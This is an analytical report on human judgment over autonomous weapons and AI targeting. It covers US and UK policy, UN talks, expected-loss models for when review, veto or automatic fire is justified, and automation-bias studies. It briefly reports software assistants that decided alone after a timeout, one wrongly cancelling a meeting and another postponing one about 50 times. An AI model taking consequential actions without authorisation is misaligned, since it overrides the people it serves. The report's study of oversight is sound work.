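The Geneva Conventions, which bind every state mentioned here, require states to search for people alleged to have committed grave breaches, the most serious violations, and bring them before a court. The Protocol adds some unlawful attacks to the list of grave breaches and requires commanders to report violations and act against those responsible. The Red Cross's study of customary law describes a broader duty to investigate war crimes allegedly committed by a state's own forces or nationals.

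A civilian death triggers the duty to investigate only if there is reason to suspect a crime. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, such as knowledge or, on some views, recklessness. If a strike kills civilians because a classifier fails in fog and nobody could have foreseen it, investigators may rightly find no crime, although the state may still owe reparation. The wider reviews that could discover such a fault therefore depend mostly on policy. The treaties do not require anyone to log which objects a program considered or the confidence scores it displayed.

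### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Deputy Defence Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version of US Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In an August 2018 paper, the US government explained that the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no fixed meaning, and that the appropriate level can differ even between functions of one weapon. American policy thus allows the level of human judgment to differ between stages, but does not set a level for any stage.

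The directive also leaves out much of the engagement cycle. It applies only to weapons, so a program that just recommends targets does not need the directive's special review. A force can therefore comply with the directive while software nominates nearly all of its targets. The directive excludes mines as well.

Autonomous weapons that the directive does cover need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, and Congress has required notification of such waivers.

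Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including human-supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against fast or massed attacks, provided those systems select only objects, not people, as targets.

Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, they must test it again. A weapon that cannot stay within its limits must "terminate the engagement" or request an operator's input. Deveraux reads this as an obligation to self-destruct or return to base if it cannot reach anyone, but the wording could also mean that the weapon circles without attacking.

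The rule offers less protection when something changes inside the limits. When a school bus stops beside a launcher in the permitted area, the drone has to break off only if someone made the absence of such vehicles one of its limits. The directive also sets no maximum area or duration, so the protection depends on the limits the commander chooses.

### The revision that Trump ordered

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. It directs security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some of the previous administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until the beginning of September, to rewrite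 Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons.

Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would limit the danger to American and allied troops if the revised directive shortened testing or reduced human judgment (Gallego, 2026). Just Security described the update as pending on 24 July. The Pentagon does not seem to have published it since then, although it could have completed it without releasing it. The 2023 version therefore remains the best guide to American policy. The law requires the defence secretary to notify congressional committees of any change within 30 days.

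The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in 2026 without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes the new edition, which officials approved in April. The doctrine describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also states that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

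If the "actions" that AI could initiate include attacks, a human's role would change from consenting to an attack to vetoing one. The change would be much smaller if "actions" meant only things like redirecting a camera or requesting another image. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official's statement and the doctrine can both be true, since the doctrine's passage about AI initiating actions is in a chapter on the future. But doctrine cannot override the directive, so the revised directive will matter more for what commanders may do.

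### Deveraux's proposal for judgment throughout the engagement

Deveraux, writing for the US Army War College, thinks the directive explains how to develop autonomous weapons but gives commanders little guidance on using them. He notes that "appropriate" appears nearly two dozen times in a short document. He thinks the debate is too focused on what an operator can do after activating a weapon, and he wants the Pentagon to define the judgment it expects throughout the engagement.

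His framework has four parts. Under certification, the armed forces would train and qualify the people who plan for or use these weapons. Rules on authority would set which commanders may release which weapon. A division or joint task force might control a weapon that flies deep into enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could release a less controversial one. Restrictions would cover target types, flight paths, engagement areas and the time a weapon may operate without human contact. Accountability would include set procedures for investigating unintended attacks and perhaps a shared database, similar to the one for aviation accidents.

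Staff would work through a checklist of these restrictions before a mission. The checklist would improve on a general demand for "appropriate" judgment because investigators could later see which question staff failed to ask. Deveraux would rather forbid certain uses than list the few permitted ones. For example, a force could rule out attacks on people or on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones, and leave commanders to judge other uses in context.

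The weakest part of the argument concerns what happens after launch. Deveraux wants policy to affirm that lawful planning by a trained and certified staff satisfies the requirement for human judgment. He would also redefine the loop so that every weapon counts as under human control, because people design it and choose its mission. But that definition would cover both a well-planned strike and a reckless one, so the term would no longer distinguish them. Good planning also cannot fully replace the duty to cancel an attack, because that duty concerns facts that emerge after planning ends. The framework would be stronger if it required a recall link wherever one is feasible and a written reason wherever one isn't.

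### A minimum set by Congress

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that doctrine alone cannot contain the risks and that a person who has no time to think only approves the machine's decision. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the requirement for a mission if they notified Congress, and the law would exempt defensive systems that must act without delay.

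The proposal is unclear about whether a weapon may fire if the operator does not respond. ARI writes that the five-second minimum would make semi-autonomous operation the default, which suggests that a person would have to approve each target. But it also describes the five seconds as a chance to intervene. A weapon that displayed a target, waited five seconds and then fired unless the operator stopped it would provide that chance without requiring approval. Legislators who want to require consent would have to write that the weapon may not fire without the operator's approval.

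A minimum time also does not correct faulty evidence on the screen. ARI's second proposal would partly address this problem by requiring suppliers to show, before the Pentagon awards a contract, that their systems meet standards for robustness, human oversight and explainability, among others. A standard document would list each system's training data, known faults and unsuitable uses. Commanders would then have better grounds for not using a program in a city if it was trained in open desert.

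The Deveraux and ARI proposals could both be adopted, since Deveraux mainly regulates preparation and ARI protects a moment before the attack. They would conflict over a weapon that operates without a radio link. Deveraux would allow it if a certified staff had planned its mission properly, whereas ARI would require a waiver unless the weapon belonged to an exempt defensive class. Under ARI's plan, Congress would at least learn how often commanders send out weapons that nobody can supervise.

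### British policy

The United Kingdom calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence explained in its 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* that people could supervise such a weapon in real time or control it through limits they set beforehand. British policy thus accepts preauthorisation in principle, as the American directive does.

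British ministers have also said that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. What that promise rules out depends on how "autonomous" is defined. British doctrine once reserved the word for systems that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, a standard no existing weapon would meet. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a practical definition, and the government declined. A weapon that meets the standard American definition could therefore enter British service without clearly breaking the promise. As a party to the Protocol, the United Kingdom would still have to review the weapon under Article 36.

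### What the UN experts agreed

Diplomats discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, and a group of government experts prepares their decisions.

In 2018 the group's chair, the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill, set out points at which people can exercise control. They were, in order: political direction before development, research, testing and certification, deployment and training, use and the ability to abort, and assessment after use. His list resembles dividing authority by stage of an engagement, but it follows the life of a weapon and does not treat finding and tracking a target as separate steps.

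Later texts were more specific about use. According to Deveraux, the experts agreed in 2019 that humans must remain responsible because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Their 2023 report called for limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, and for training the people involved.

On 5 September 2026 the group agreed on elements for a possible agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes what remained in the text after the final night and what states removed. The organisation judged the text "significantly watered down", but it campaigns for a treaty and so has an interest in the outcome. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report, confirms that the text is non-binding and that the United States sought flexibility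 on human judgment.

| Stage | What the September text does, according to Human Rights Watch |
|---|---|
| Before use | States removed references to design and development, and to predictability and reliability |
| Finding and tracking | No separate rule in Human Rights Watch's account |
| Attack | The text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply |
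| Review | States removed references to explainability and traceability |

The removals do not cancel any existing duty, and parties to the Protocol must still review new weapons. But the removals matter for review after an attack, which depends on traceable records. States also narrowed the text's scope from international law as a whole to the law of armed conflict and cut its reference to ethics.

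Neither Human Rights Watch nor Reuters mentions a provision on human review of AI-generated targets among the parts of the text that states kept or cut. Such a provision would matter most for programs like Lavender and Maven. The talks concern autonomous weapons, so the text probably doesn't cover a program that only proposes targets to an officer.

### The review conference of November 2026

The member states met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. Early on 21 November the conference instead extended the work for two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

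According to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference chose "develop". A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have committed states to aim for binding rules. Under the new mandate, the experts could spend two years on a text and then recommend voluntary guidelines. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was still open.

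The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to international rules. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) also lists Israel as an opponent of such rules. Russia rejects the terms that many other states want to use. In a 2024 statement that Deveraux quotes, it argued that "meaningful human control" has no general relation to law and only politicises the discussion.

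The Red Cross proposes different rules for different uses of autonomous weapons. It would ban those that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict, and restrict the rest. Opponents can fairly argue that the law of attack already applies and that a single required level of control would fit neither a ship's missile defence nor a drone over a city, which is a reason to vary the rules by use. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear mandate for negotiations.

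The number of states that support new rules depends on how support is measured. By September, 76 states had backed negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, about 55% of its membership. Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules before the November decision. In October, 163 states supported a General Assembly committee resolution that, according to the Red Cross, called for negotiating an instrument. A vote for that resolution does not necessarily mean support for a binding treaty.

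The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a deal that a large majority supports. Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that this pushes any deal towards the weakest terms that every country will accept. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. That treaty could contain stricter rules, but the United States and Russia joined neither of the earlier ones and might not join this one.

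## How should time pressure and the cost of error set the level of autonomy?

The law requires feasible precautions and American policy requires appropriate judgment, but neither settles whether a ten-second check is worth the risk of losing a target. Decision theory offers a way to decide, based on the harm a wrongful attack would cause, the harm a missed one would cause and the time a check takes. Nobody has published reliable values for a real weapon, so the examples use invented numbers, but they still show which facts change the answer and by how much.

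### The threshold for attacking

Let p be the probability that a proposed target is valid, meaning that it is what the force thinks it is and the force may lawfully attack it. Let W be the cost of a wrongful attack and M the cost of missing a valid target. An attack is wrongful with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)W. Holding fire costs something only if the target was valid, so its expected loss is pM. Attacking has the lower expected loss when (1 − p)W is less than pM, which is the same as

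p > W / (W + M)

If hitting the wrong truck is ten times as bad as letting a missile launcher escape, W might be 100 and M 10. The force should then attack only if it is more than about 91% sure that the target is a launcher. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong attack would only waste a missile on a decoy, W might be 5 with M still 10, and the threshold falls to about 33%.

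The rule needs a real probability, which a confidence score gives only if past results bear it out.

The simple rule also leaves out harm to bystanders when the target is valid. If C measures that harm, the threshold becomes W / (W + M − C). With C at 4, the threshold rises from 91% to about 94%. If C is as large as M, no degree of certainty about the target justifies the attack.

### What human review adds

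Suppose 5% of a machine's proposals are wrong, W is 100 and M is 10. The proposals' 95% accuracy is above the threshold. Attacking every proposed target gives an average loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5 per proposal, while attacking none gives 0.95 × 10 = 9.5.

If review took no time, a reviewer who stops 60% of the wrong proposals but also rejects 5% of the valid ones would cut the expected loss per proposal from 5 to 2.475. The remaining wrongful attacks contribute 0.02 × 100 = 2, and the mistaken rejections contribute 0.0475 × 10 = 0.475.

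But review does take time. Let q be the chance that the opportunity disappears before the reviewer has finished. In that case there is no attack, and the average loss is 9.5, the same as for never attacking. The expected loss with review is

(1 − q) × 2.475 + q × 9.5 = 2.475 + 7.025q

This is below 5 as long as q is below about 0.36. In this example, a force should accept losing up to roughly one opportunity in three to allow time for review, because a wrongful attack is much worse than a missed opportunity.

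If W is only 5, even instant review increases the expected loss, from 0.25 to 0.575 per proposal, because the reviewer's mistaken rejections do more damage than the wrongful attacks that review prevents would have done. At these error rates, review can be worthwhile only if W is more than about 1.6 times M.

Much depends on the assumption that the reviewer catches 60% of errors. If they caught 20%, review would be worthwhile only while q was below about 0.10. People can also make a system worse, as in the disaster-response simulations mentioned in *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008), where human advice sometimes degraded the performance of a team of software agents.

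Human review may not be enough to make up for an inaccurate machine. If 20% of its proposals were wrong, the average loss per proposal would be 20 for attacking without review, 8.4 for attacking after review and 8 for holding fire, so the force should hold fire even when a person has approved the attack.

These figures assume consent, so an unfinished review means no attack. Under a veto, the machine attacks at the last moment if the reviewer has not finished, and the expected loss is 2.475 + 2.525q. That is lower than under consent for any q above zero, because 95% of unreviewed proposals are valid, which is above the 91% threshold. When a reviewer might not finish in time, a veto is therefore better than consent only if enough unreviewed proposals are valid to meet the threshold.

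However, reviewers probably run out of time mostly on the difficult cases. If 15% of the unfinished proposals were wrong, attacking would cause an average loss of 15 per proposal and holding fire 8.5, so requiring consent would be better for these proposals. To justify a veto, a designer needs to know the error rate among the proposals reviewers don't finish, which may be much higher than the overall rate.

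### A missile approaching a ship

For a ship under missile attack, failing to fire may be far worse than firing at the wrong object. If M is 1,000 and W stays at 100, the threshold falls to about 9%, and firing at every proposal still gives an expected loss of 5. Using the same reviewer would raise the expected loss to 49.5, even if they answered instantly, because their mistaken rejections would let through almost one missile in 20.

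A well-trained crew might reject only one valid proposal in 1,000. The expected loss with their review would then be 2.95 plus about 947q, where q is the chance that they answer too late. This is below 5 only if q is under about 0.2%, which few crews could guarantee against a fast missile.

W is not always small at sea. If the object might be an airliner, W could also be 1,000. The threshold then rises to 50%, and the careful crew's review is worthwhile as long as q is below about 3%. The acceptable chance of delay is roughly fifteen times higher than before, for the same ship and missile. A captain near a civilian air route has good reason to require approval for anything that flies like an aircraft, while leaving automatic fire on for objects that approach very low and very fast.

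### When a veto is real

An operator can use a veto only if the review window is long enough for everything they have to do:

review window ≥ time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit

Transmission includes the time the weapon takes to respond. Suppose an operator needs, on average, two seconds to notice a proposal, five to understand it, three to decide and one to send the order, 11 seconds in all. If the total is normally distributed with a standard deviation of four seconds, about 40% of vetoes will arrive too late for a 12-second window. For 95% of them to arrive in time, the window has to be nearly 18 seconds.

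Late vetoes reduce the reviewer's value. If a reviewer would recognise 60% of wrong proposals but only 60% of their vetoes arrive in time, they stop 36% of wrong proposals.

A louder alarm can help an operator notice sooner, and a better radio link can speed up transmission, but understanding is harder to speed up because it depends on whether the operator was already following the situation. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* cites research that divides awareness into perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. An operator who is still working out what is on the screen cannot yet judge what it will do next.

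People can react within a few seconds if they have practised one simple response. When two airliners are on course to collide, a warning system tells the pilots to climb or descend, and they are supposed to start within five seconds. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, notes that pilots may disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong. He also describes a system on combat aircraft that warns the pilot of an imminent crash into the ground and takes over if the pilot does not react. This too gives the pilot a veto, but the computer's default action is to pull the aircraft up.

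A force can test a veto by running exercises in which some of the machine's proposals are wrong and counting how many of those the operator stops before the simulated weapon hits. An exercise cannot show whether the veto works if the machine is always right.

### A minimum time to decide

ARI bases its proposed five-second minimum mainly on studies of drivers who take back control from automated cars. ARI writes that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of the situation, and that their awareness keeps improving until about seven seconds. For an upper limit, it cites combat identification research in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made identification significantly worse.

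Neither comparison closely matches targeting. A driver looks up at a real road and needs to stay in lane, while a targeting operator may have to judge from a screen whether two sensors have detected the same boat. The ten-second finding concerns old data, which is not a problem for an operator who spends ten seconds studying a live picture. ARI's own example also suggests that five seconds is too short. When an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet during the invasion of Iraq, the operator had less than ten seconds to decide. ARI concedes that its minimum would not fix that problem but says it could make a fix possible.

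The minimum would still rule out attacks that nobody had a chance to consider, and for many kinds of target, few would disappear during the wait. If targets stay exposed for ten minutes on average and are equally likely to disappear at any moment, a five-second wait loses fewer than 1% of them. If they stay exposed for one minute on average, it loses about 8%. Both figures are far below the 36% limit in the worked example, but that limit assumed a reviewer who catches 60% of errors. A reviewer with five seconds probably catches far fewer, and at a 20% catch rate the limit was only 10%.

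The main objection is that a delay gives opponents an advantage, and ARI accepts that a five-second minimum would do so if China or Russia fielded systems that engage at machine speed. It would exempt some defensive systems, including Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds. ARI also argues that forces already operate with delays from slow data links and limited computing power. That reply is weak because the five seconds might add to those delays.

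The objection is more serious when the target can shoot back. In a fight between two armed drones, five seconds may well decide which survives. The same five seconds make almost no difference against a parked launcher or a supply depot, so the objection is a better argument for exempting targets that can shoot back than for having no minimum.

In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli also opposes slowing autonomous systems to human speed. He proposes a mechanism outside the AI model that holds any high-stakes action for a limited time and aborts it if authorisation does not arrive. Low-stakes actions, such as repositioning or collecting more sensor data, could go ahead without a person's approval. Because the mechanism is separate from the model, an enemy who deceived the model would not remove the restriction.

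His scheme removes the ambiguity in ARI's because the attack stops if no one responds. But for the strikes it covers, it would be as slow as ordinary consent, so it only limits the delay to the gravest actions. Aborting is also the wrong default when a ship is about to be hit.

### Handing a decision over and taking it back

A machine that asks for approval and gets no answer can keep waiting, ask someone else, try to gain time or act on its own. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes this problem in software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch for researchers at the University of Southern California. An early version asked its user whether they were coming to a meeting and then waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other participants sat in the room. The developers added a five-minute limit, after which the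 assistant decided for itself. One assistant then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit expired.

Their model compares whole sequences of actions, such as asking the user, delaying the meeting and then deciding alone. If a person keeps control throughout, the expected value is

∫ P(t) [Q(t) − C(t)] dt

P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of the decision and C(t) is the penalty for having waited that long. An action that gains time reduces later waiting penalties but carries a penalty of its own. The machine should take back control once the expected penalty for waiting longer exceeds the difference in quality between the person's decision and its own.

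It follows that a machine that was right to ask should keep waiting if the chance of a reply in the next minute stays constant and each further minute adds no more expected harm than the last. Most fixed time limits don't account for this. In the armed drone case, suppose that the truck is equally likely to disappear at any moment and stays in view for another ten minutes on average. With the figures from the worked example, review is worthwhile if the operator takes less than about 5.6 minutes on average to reply. After four minutes of silence the calculation is the same as at the start, unless the silence suggests that the link has failed. When a missile is approaching a ship, by contrast, waiting becomes more dangerous with every second, so the system should stop waiting at some point.

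Scerri and colleagues also found, in one version of the model, that gaining time helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high. Extra time is useless if the person can't be reached and unnecessary if they are about to answer. A force could gain time by sending a second drone to keep the truck in view or by turning a ship away from a missile. But a system can delay too often. In the office, one assistant postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

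In the office, most good sequences ended with the software making the decision, because a mediocre choice was better than leaving colleagues waiting. A weapon's sequence can end with holding fire instead. The developers also let users forbid particular actions even when the calculation favoured them, and a weapon would need such limits even more.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) recommends such models for today's AI agents. It warns that passing a decision to a person is ineffective if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

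Inagaki examined a case with much less time. If an engine fails during take-off, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed, called V1, and otherwise continue. The pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, understand the situation, decide and begin to stop. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

Inagaki compared the expected losses and concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. Well below V1, the pilot should have authority. Close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate. In between, the choice depends on the situation. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) point out that an earlier expected-value analysis considered only how accurate each decision-maker was. When time also matters, a less accurate computer can be the better choice if the pilot would respond too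 late.

Better displays did not remove the need to transfer authority. The correct response to an "engine failure" alert changes at V1 from stopping to continuing the takeoff, so Inagaki suggested displaying the required action instead. In experiments, he and his colleagues found that decisions were less accurate with the improved display alone than when authority could move between pilot and computer.

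This supports automatic fire in missile defence better than automatic attack elsewhere. An aircraft on a runway will either stop or take off, so doing nothing is also a choice and can be fatal, as it can in missile defence. A drone that gets no answer about whether to attack a truck can usually fly on without attacking.

### When time is short and an error is grave

If unreviewed attack proposals fall short of the threshold and nobody can check them, the force should hold fire, because a lack of time for review does not by itself justify an attack. The decision is hard when holding fire would also have very bad consequences.

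*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a US Naval Postgraduate School project (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), shows how speed can push automation into the most dangerous decisions. The project divided the engagement cycle into 17 steps and set the level of automation for each according to the risk of an error. Data collection would be fully automatic. For the two riskiest steps, checking how close friendly forces were and selecting the form of attack, the computer would only offer a few options for a person to choose from.

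They then simulated a missile that would arrive in 9.72 minutes. The defence failed in all 1,000 runs, and the missile struck while the operator was still selecting the attack. After they increased the automation of six steps, including the two riskiest, the defence succeeded every time.

The simulation shows that the team's risk-based levels were incompatible with its assumptions about time, but it is poor evidence about real crews. The team had no measurements of how long people take. It allowed nearly three and a half minutes for each human step, a figure it got by taking the time between a long-range radar detecting a drone and the drone arriving, almost an hour, and dividing it by 17. It also assumed that every interceptor would hit and that the computer would not choose wrongly, so more automation could only help in the simulation. A real force would first want to know whether trained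 people could make the two riskiest decisions in 30 seconds, particularly if the fast early steps left them several minutes.

Restricting a weapon beforehand is often better than rushing a person or removing the person from the decision, because a restriction takes no time when the attack comes. Limits on place, duration or target type work by excluding the situations in which most errors would occur. The table gives the expected loss per proposal for several arrangements, using a version of the earlier example with W at 100 and M at 10. In this version, five of 100 proposals are wrong, and four of the wrong ones and 25 of the valid ones are in a town.

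| Arrangement | Review always in time | Review too late in 20% of cases | Review too late in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack everywhere without review | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Consent everywhere | 2.48 | 3.88 | 5.99 |
| Veto everywhere | 2.48 | 2.98 | 3.74 |
| No attacks in the town, no review elsewhere | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Consent in the town, no review elsewhere | 2.73 | 2.88 | 3.11 |

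Reviewing every proposal is best when reviews always finish in time. As delays become more common, it becomes better to review only proposals for attacks in the town, where about 14% are wrong, and to preauthorise attacks elsewhere, where about 1.4% are wrong. Once more than about 15% of reviews come too late, closing the town to attacks is better than requiring consent for every attack.

The advantage depends on knowing where the errors are. An enemy that learns where the boundary is may also move its launchers into the town. If 60 of the 95 valid targets were there, closing the town would cost 7 per proposal, more than attacking everywhere without review. This would not justify unreviewed attacks in the town, because W is probably higher where more people live, but the force would need more reviewers or better sensors and would have to let some launchers go.

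### Higher approval for greater civilian harm

Armed forces already require more senior approval when they expect more civilians to die. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any planned strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that year that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all had been approved. The rule may still have led commanders to change or drop other plans to stay below the limit.

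The model helps explain why slower approval can be reasonable. With the other figures from the worked example unchanged, review is worthwhile at a W of 50 if it loses no more than about 13% of opportunities. At a W of 150, the limit rises to about 67%. From 190 upwards, holding fire is at least as good as attacking without review, so no amount of delay would justify skipping review. A 20-minute call to a general may therefore be well worth making when the target is a truck beside a market, but not when the truck is in the desert.

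A senior officer's approval only helps if the officer adds knowledge or judgment that the operator lacks. The officer may understand the wider campaign better and weigh the advantage of the strike more soberly, but may also know less about who is in the building. If the officer relies on the same file as the operator, their approval does not make the identification more certain.

The estimate of civilian harm also determines who decides. If software counts active phones and estimates that four people are in a building when there are 40, a junior officer may decide on the strike without a senior officer ever hearing of it. An independent check on the estimate is therefore most useful for strikes that fall just below the limit for senior approval.

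Policy can raise the required certainty as well as the rank. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* describes an American counterterrorism policy that required "reasonable certainty" that the approved target was present and "near certainty" that no civilians would be hurt. The Obama administration had required near certainty about the target's presence too. The excerpted standards give no percentages, but the threshold rule could illustrate such a change. Requiring 95% certainty is right if a wrongful attack is 19 times as bad as a missed one, and requiring 80% is right if it is four times as bad.

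### Can anyone compare these costs?

The obvious objection to the model is that W and M have no common unit. One may be the deaths of a family and the other the chance that a launcher fires next week. Assigning a number to each can make a moral judgement look like a measurement. The harms also fall on different people, and an officer may give more weight to their own soldiers than to foreign civilians without saying so.

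People who refuse to write down a ratio still act as if some ratio were right when they attack at 80% certainty but not at 70%, as does a developer who sets the threshold in a program. Stating the ratio at least lets others challenge it. The model requires only the ratio of W to M, and it can show how much disagreement about that ratio matters. In the worked example, if review takes almost no time, attacking after review is the best choice for any W between about 16 and 450, so people who put W at 50 and at 400 can agree on it. If review loses half the opportunities, attacking after review is a mistake for someone who puts W at 100 but right for someone who puts it at 150. An accountable person has to settle that dispute, because the calculation cannot.

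A different objection is that the law does not simply minimise expected cost, although it leaves room for some of the same reasoning. Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, argues in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that how much doubt an attacker may accept depends on the circumstances. More uncertainty may be tolerable when the target is more valuable, and less when a mistake would do greater harm. The US law of war manual likewise lists as factors the time available, the risk to civilians from an error, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage.

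Schmitt would also discount the target's value by the chance that the attack fails to destroy it or that its destruction achieves little. In the worked example, if the attack had a 70% chance of destroying the launcher and destroying it had a 50% chance of mattering, M would fall from 10 to 3.5. The threshold would rise from 91% to about 97%, and the machine's proposals would no longer meet it.

The threshold rule can make a force more cautious than the law requires, but it cannot authorise an attack that the law forbids, however high M is. With M at 1,000 and W at 100, the rule would permit an attack on a person who was only 10% likely to be a fighter, which the presumption of civilian status forbids. In 2016 Schmitt and two other lawyers argued that the presumption applies at least where most of the evidence points to civilian status or the officer is not fairly confident that the person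 is a lawful target.

The duty to verify a target works in a similar way. In the model, review was never worthwhile when W was 5. But attackers must still do what is feasible to verify a target, even if the only thing they might hit by mistake is a civilian's cheap, empty lorry. The law also judges each attack on the information available at the time, so a good average result is no defence for an operator who attacks when a school bus is visible on the screen.

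Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, also use formulae to show how the factors in a targeting decision depend on one another. They reject a fixed level of certainty for every attack and warn against reducing targeting to a mechanical calculation. A designer can reasonably use the model before a mission to choose between consent, a veto and tighter limits. It is much less suitable for a program that computes W and M for each person on the screen and fires when the inequality holds.

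## How well do people check machine advice under time pressure?

The worked example in the last section assumed that a reviewer catches 60% of a machine's wrong proposals, and much of the case for human review depended on that figure. The rate varies widely in experiments. West Point cadets mostly kept to their own judgement when an AI gave them wrong advice about an aircraft, while volunteers in another experiment deferred to a robot's random advice more than half the time. Both the kind of advice and the evidence available to check it affect the rate. Researchers know less about how time pressure affects it.

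Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong machine output, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Most experiments on targeting measure only errors of commission.

### Advice about facts and advice about actions

In *Status or Recommendation* (1990), Crocoll and Coury had students identify aircraft in a simulated air-defence task with a computer's help. Some students saw status information, meaning the computer's judgement of what the aircraft was, while others saw a recommendation about whether to fire. Both aids helped when the computer was right, but wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information.

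A likely reason is that someone who reads "hostile" still has to decide whether to fire, and may look at the aircraft's speed or course while deciding. The word "fire" combines an identification with a recommendation, so the operator has less to think about and fewer chances to notice that the identification is wrong.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested this with a task closer to command work, in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen participants chose, under time pressure, which friendly unit should attack which enemy unit. One form of support only organised the relevant information, while three others gave advice, ranging from a ranked list of options to a single best choice. When the aid was right 80% of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more with all three forms of advice than with organised information. When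 it was right only 60% of the time, errors in the information hurt performance too, so an information aid is safer only while its information is fairly good.

A middle course may be to give the recommendation along with the facts that determine whether it is reliable. In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, 17 participants rerouted surveillance aircraft at short notice with an aid that was right 80% of the time. They did worse when the aid was wrong, but the drop was smaller when the display included the conditions that affected its reliability. In a targeting display, such a condition might be the age of the image used for an identification. The experiment was small, though, and did not involve decisions to attack.

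Mary Cummings argued in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) that high levels of automation are inadvisable in military command, where time is short, conditions keep changing and no aid is perfectly reliable. She wrote that people given a computer's solution tend to stop looking for evidence against it, and that time pressure makes this worse. She mainly discusses earlier experiments and accidents, so the paper is better evidence of how the problem arises than of how common it is.

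### When the machine chooses the action

A 2014 meta-analysis in the journal *Human Factors* combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. It used Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (0.51) and worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34). It was also associated with somewhat lower workload and poorer understanding of the situation.

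The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that crossed the boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that selects an action. In these, the correlations were 0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. This supports dividing authority where the machine starts to choose what to do, which in an engagement is the "target" step.

The −0.90 needs caution, however, because only two of the six experiments supplied data on breakdowns. The meta-analysis also ranked conditions by whether their differences were statistically significant, ignoring how large they were. Breakdowns also differ from bad advice, since an operator knows something is wrong when the screen goes blank but may not notice a confident misidentification. The result therefore applies more directly to jamming and lost links than to a program that recommends the wrong truck as a target.

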